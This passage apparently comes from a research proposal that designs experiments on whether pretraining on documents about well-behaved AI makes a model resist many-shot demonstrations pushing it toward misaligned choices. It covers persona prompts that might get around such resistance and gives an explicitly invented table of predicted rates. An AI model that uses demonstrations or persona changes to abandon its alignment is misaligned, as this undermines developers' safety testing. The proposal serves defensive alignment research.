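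Comparing the aligned model directly with the ordinary one could mislead, because a lower prior on the misaligned action can look like a flatter slope in short prompts. Researchers could avoid this by fine-tuning the ordinary model on good choices until both models choose that action equally often without demonstrations. Good behaviour would then come mostly from pretraining in the aligned model and mostly from fine-tuning in the ordinary one.

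The questions that the invented documents covered could supply the fine-tuning data. About 300 of the textbook questions could serve as demonstrations and the other 1,200 as test questions. The models should have similar average rates and a similar spread of log odds across the questions, since a wider spread can flatten an average curve by itself.

The invented figures below show the percentage of misaligned choices under each prediction. They assume that each demonstration gives the ordinary model 0.2 nats of evidence.

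| Model | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29 | 75 | 96 | 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| Ordinary, fine-tuned to match | 10 | 44 | 85 | 99.7 | over 99.9 |
| Aligned in pretraining, only the prior changed | 10 | 44 | 85 | 99.7 | over 99.9 |
| Aligned in pretraining, half the evidence | 10 | 22 | 44 | 85 | over 99.9 |
| Aligned in pretraining, limit of 40 per cent | 10 | 28 | 38 | 40 | 40 |

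If the aligned model's curve is the same as the matched model's, pretraining changed only the prior, or changed the rate no more than fine-tuning did. If the curve rises more slowly but keeps rising, each demonstration carries less evidence. If it levels off, pretraining has imposed a limit equivalent to a floor in NLL. The longer prompts are essential because the last two outcomes are hard to tell apart at 10 demonstrations but very different at 40.

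The aligned model's curve could also rise faster than the matched model's. That would support the idea that the good documents made misaligned choices easier to recognise, but it could also happen if fine-tuning had flattened the matched model's curve.

#### Checking the effect of the matching itself

Fine-tuning could change the slope as well as the starting point, as it did in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment. Log-odds plots for the ordinary model before and after matching would show whether the slope changed.

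Activation steering offers a second way to match the models. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, it left the rate almost unchanged. If the aligned model's curve matches that of a steered copy of the ordinary model, pretraining probably worked much as steering does, by changing only the prior.

Tice and colleagues have already trained two nearly matched models. The first saw good examples throughout pretraining. The second was a version of the ordinary model given a billion extra tokens at the very end of pretraining, half of them from the good documents. After post-training, with the prompt that described a helpful AI assistant, the first made misaligned choices on 14.1 per cent of the questions that the documents covered, and the second on 14.3 per cent. Comparing their many-shot curves would need no further training and would show whether early exposure matters when ordinary behaviour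 is the same. The comparison is imperfect because the first model also read about eleven times as many tokens of the good documents.

### Telling resistance from poor learning

A flat curve would be much less impressive if the model had become bad at learning from examples, and Tice and colleagues' benchmark results make this a real possibility. With 25 examples in the prompt, the model trained with good documents throughout answered 74 per cent of easy science questions correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary model. With 10 examples, it scored 55 per cent on questions about everyday physical tasks, where guessing gives 50, while the ordinary model scored 66. The models scored within two points of each other on two tests without examples.

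The loss was inconsistent, though. A model trained on both filtered data and good documents scored 84 and 66 per cent on the same two tests with examples, but only 24 per cent on mathematics, compared with 35 for the ordinary model. Chance differences between training runs may explain much of this.

The test therefore needs a harmless task in the same format, such as choosing between two holidays, with demonstrations that always choose the one the model would normally turn down. Researchers could pick questions on which both models initially choose that option about 10 per cent of the time. If the aligned model changes its choices half as fast as the matched model on both tasks, it is slower to learn from examples in general. If it is slower only on the misaligned choices, it has some specific resistance to them. Ackerman and Panickssery's task of labelling strings of digits served the same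 purpose, but a task about preferences would be closer to the misaligned choices being tested.

Demonstrations can also teach a shortcut. Always picking the longest option scored 46 per cent on the original version of the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used. If the misaligned options tended to be longer, a model could learn to choose long answers and appear to have become misaligned. The options should therefore be similar in length. They should also appear in both orders, because Tice and colleagues' ordinary model had the strongest bias between the first and second options, and an uncorrected bias could be mistaken for a difference in alignment.

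The remaining possibility, raised by Kim and colleagues' results, is that a prompt's length alone weakens the model's usual behaviour. Prompts of the same length that show well-behaved choices would test this.

### Adding a persona at each length

The same test could show whether any protection applies only to the AI character or to the model as a whole. Researchers would repeat it at 0, 10, 40 and 160 demonstrations with three system prompts: one describing an AI assistant, one an AI that looks after its own interests, and one an ordinary human professional.

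If a persona and the demonstrations act as separate pieces of evidence about the speaker, each persona should shift the whole line on a log-odds chart up or down by a constant amount. A hostile persona would then have the same effect as a fixed number of demonstrations. If the lines fanned out instead, that would mean the persona changes how much each demonstration affects the model.

Tice and colleagues' documents were all about AI, so their model's advantage might shrink when the prompt describes a human. If its curve is flatter for the AI assistant but not for the human, the resistance is tied to a character, and a prompt can get around it by changing the character. If the curve is flatter for all three personas, pretraining has changed something more general. A curve that stays flat until the prompt adds the hostile persona would worry developers most, because the model would look safe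 in tests that use only demonstrations.

The models from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* would suit a version of this test for reflections. Researchers could keep the special marker and change the described character, then keep the character and change the marker. A difference in slope between the early and late models would be good evidence that timing matters.

### What single runs and small models leave open

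With 1,200 questions, the standard error of a rate near 50 per cent is about 1.4 percentage points, so the test could easily distinguish the table's 44 per cent from its 22 per cent. But the standard error accounts only for the choice of questions. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, and another run on the same data might give a different slope. They cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable from run to run, but nobody seems to have checked this for many-shot slopes.

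They estimate that a complete run costs about $35,000. Two more copies each of the ordinary and aligned models would therefore cost about $140,000, which is modest for an AI company but a lot for a university group.

Repeating the experiment many times would take less compute with Arora and colleagues' artificial models, the largest of which has 114 million parameters. Researchers could make one of the five sources in the training text much rarer, or leave it out, and fit the curves again. If pretraining data changes only the prior, a source that supplies 1 per cent of the text should have a fitted prior near 1 per cent and the same evidence per example as before. A missing source should produce a floor. The models would need at least three layers, since those with fewer did not learn from examples at all. Because the models have no characters or values, they could test only the theory, not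 the methods.

A flat curve would be harder to interpret in models as small as Tice and colleagues'. Larger models usually learn faster from demonstrations. They may also keep less of what the documents taught, since the effect was smaller in the more capable model that OpenAI trained on the same documents. Tice and colleagues' models were also pretrained mostly on sequences of 2,048 tokens and saw longer ones only in midtraining, so they may make poor use of a prompt eight times that length. A curve that stays flat for 160 demonstrations could still bend with more.

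A steep curve would be more informative. If a few dozen multiple-choice answers can reverse the choices of a small model that saw good examples throughout its training, they would probably reverse those of a larger model with the same kind of training at least as quickly.
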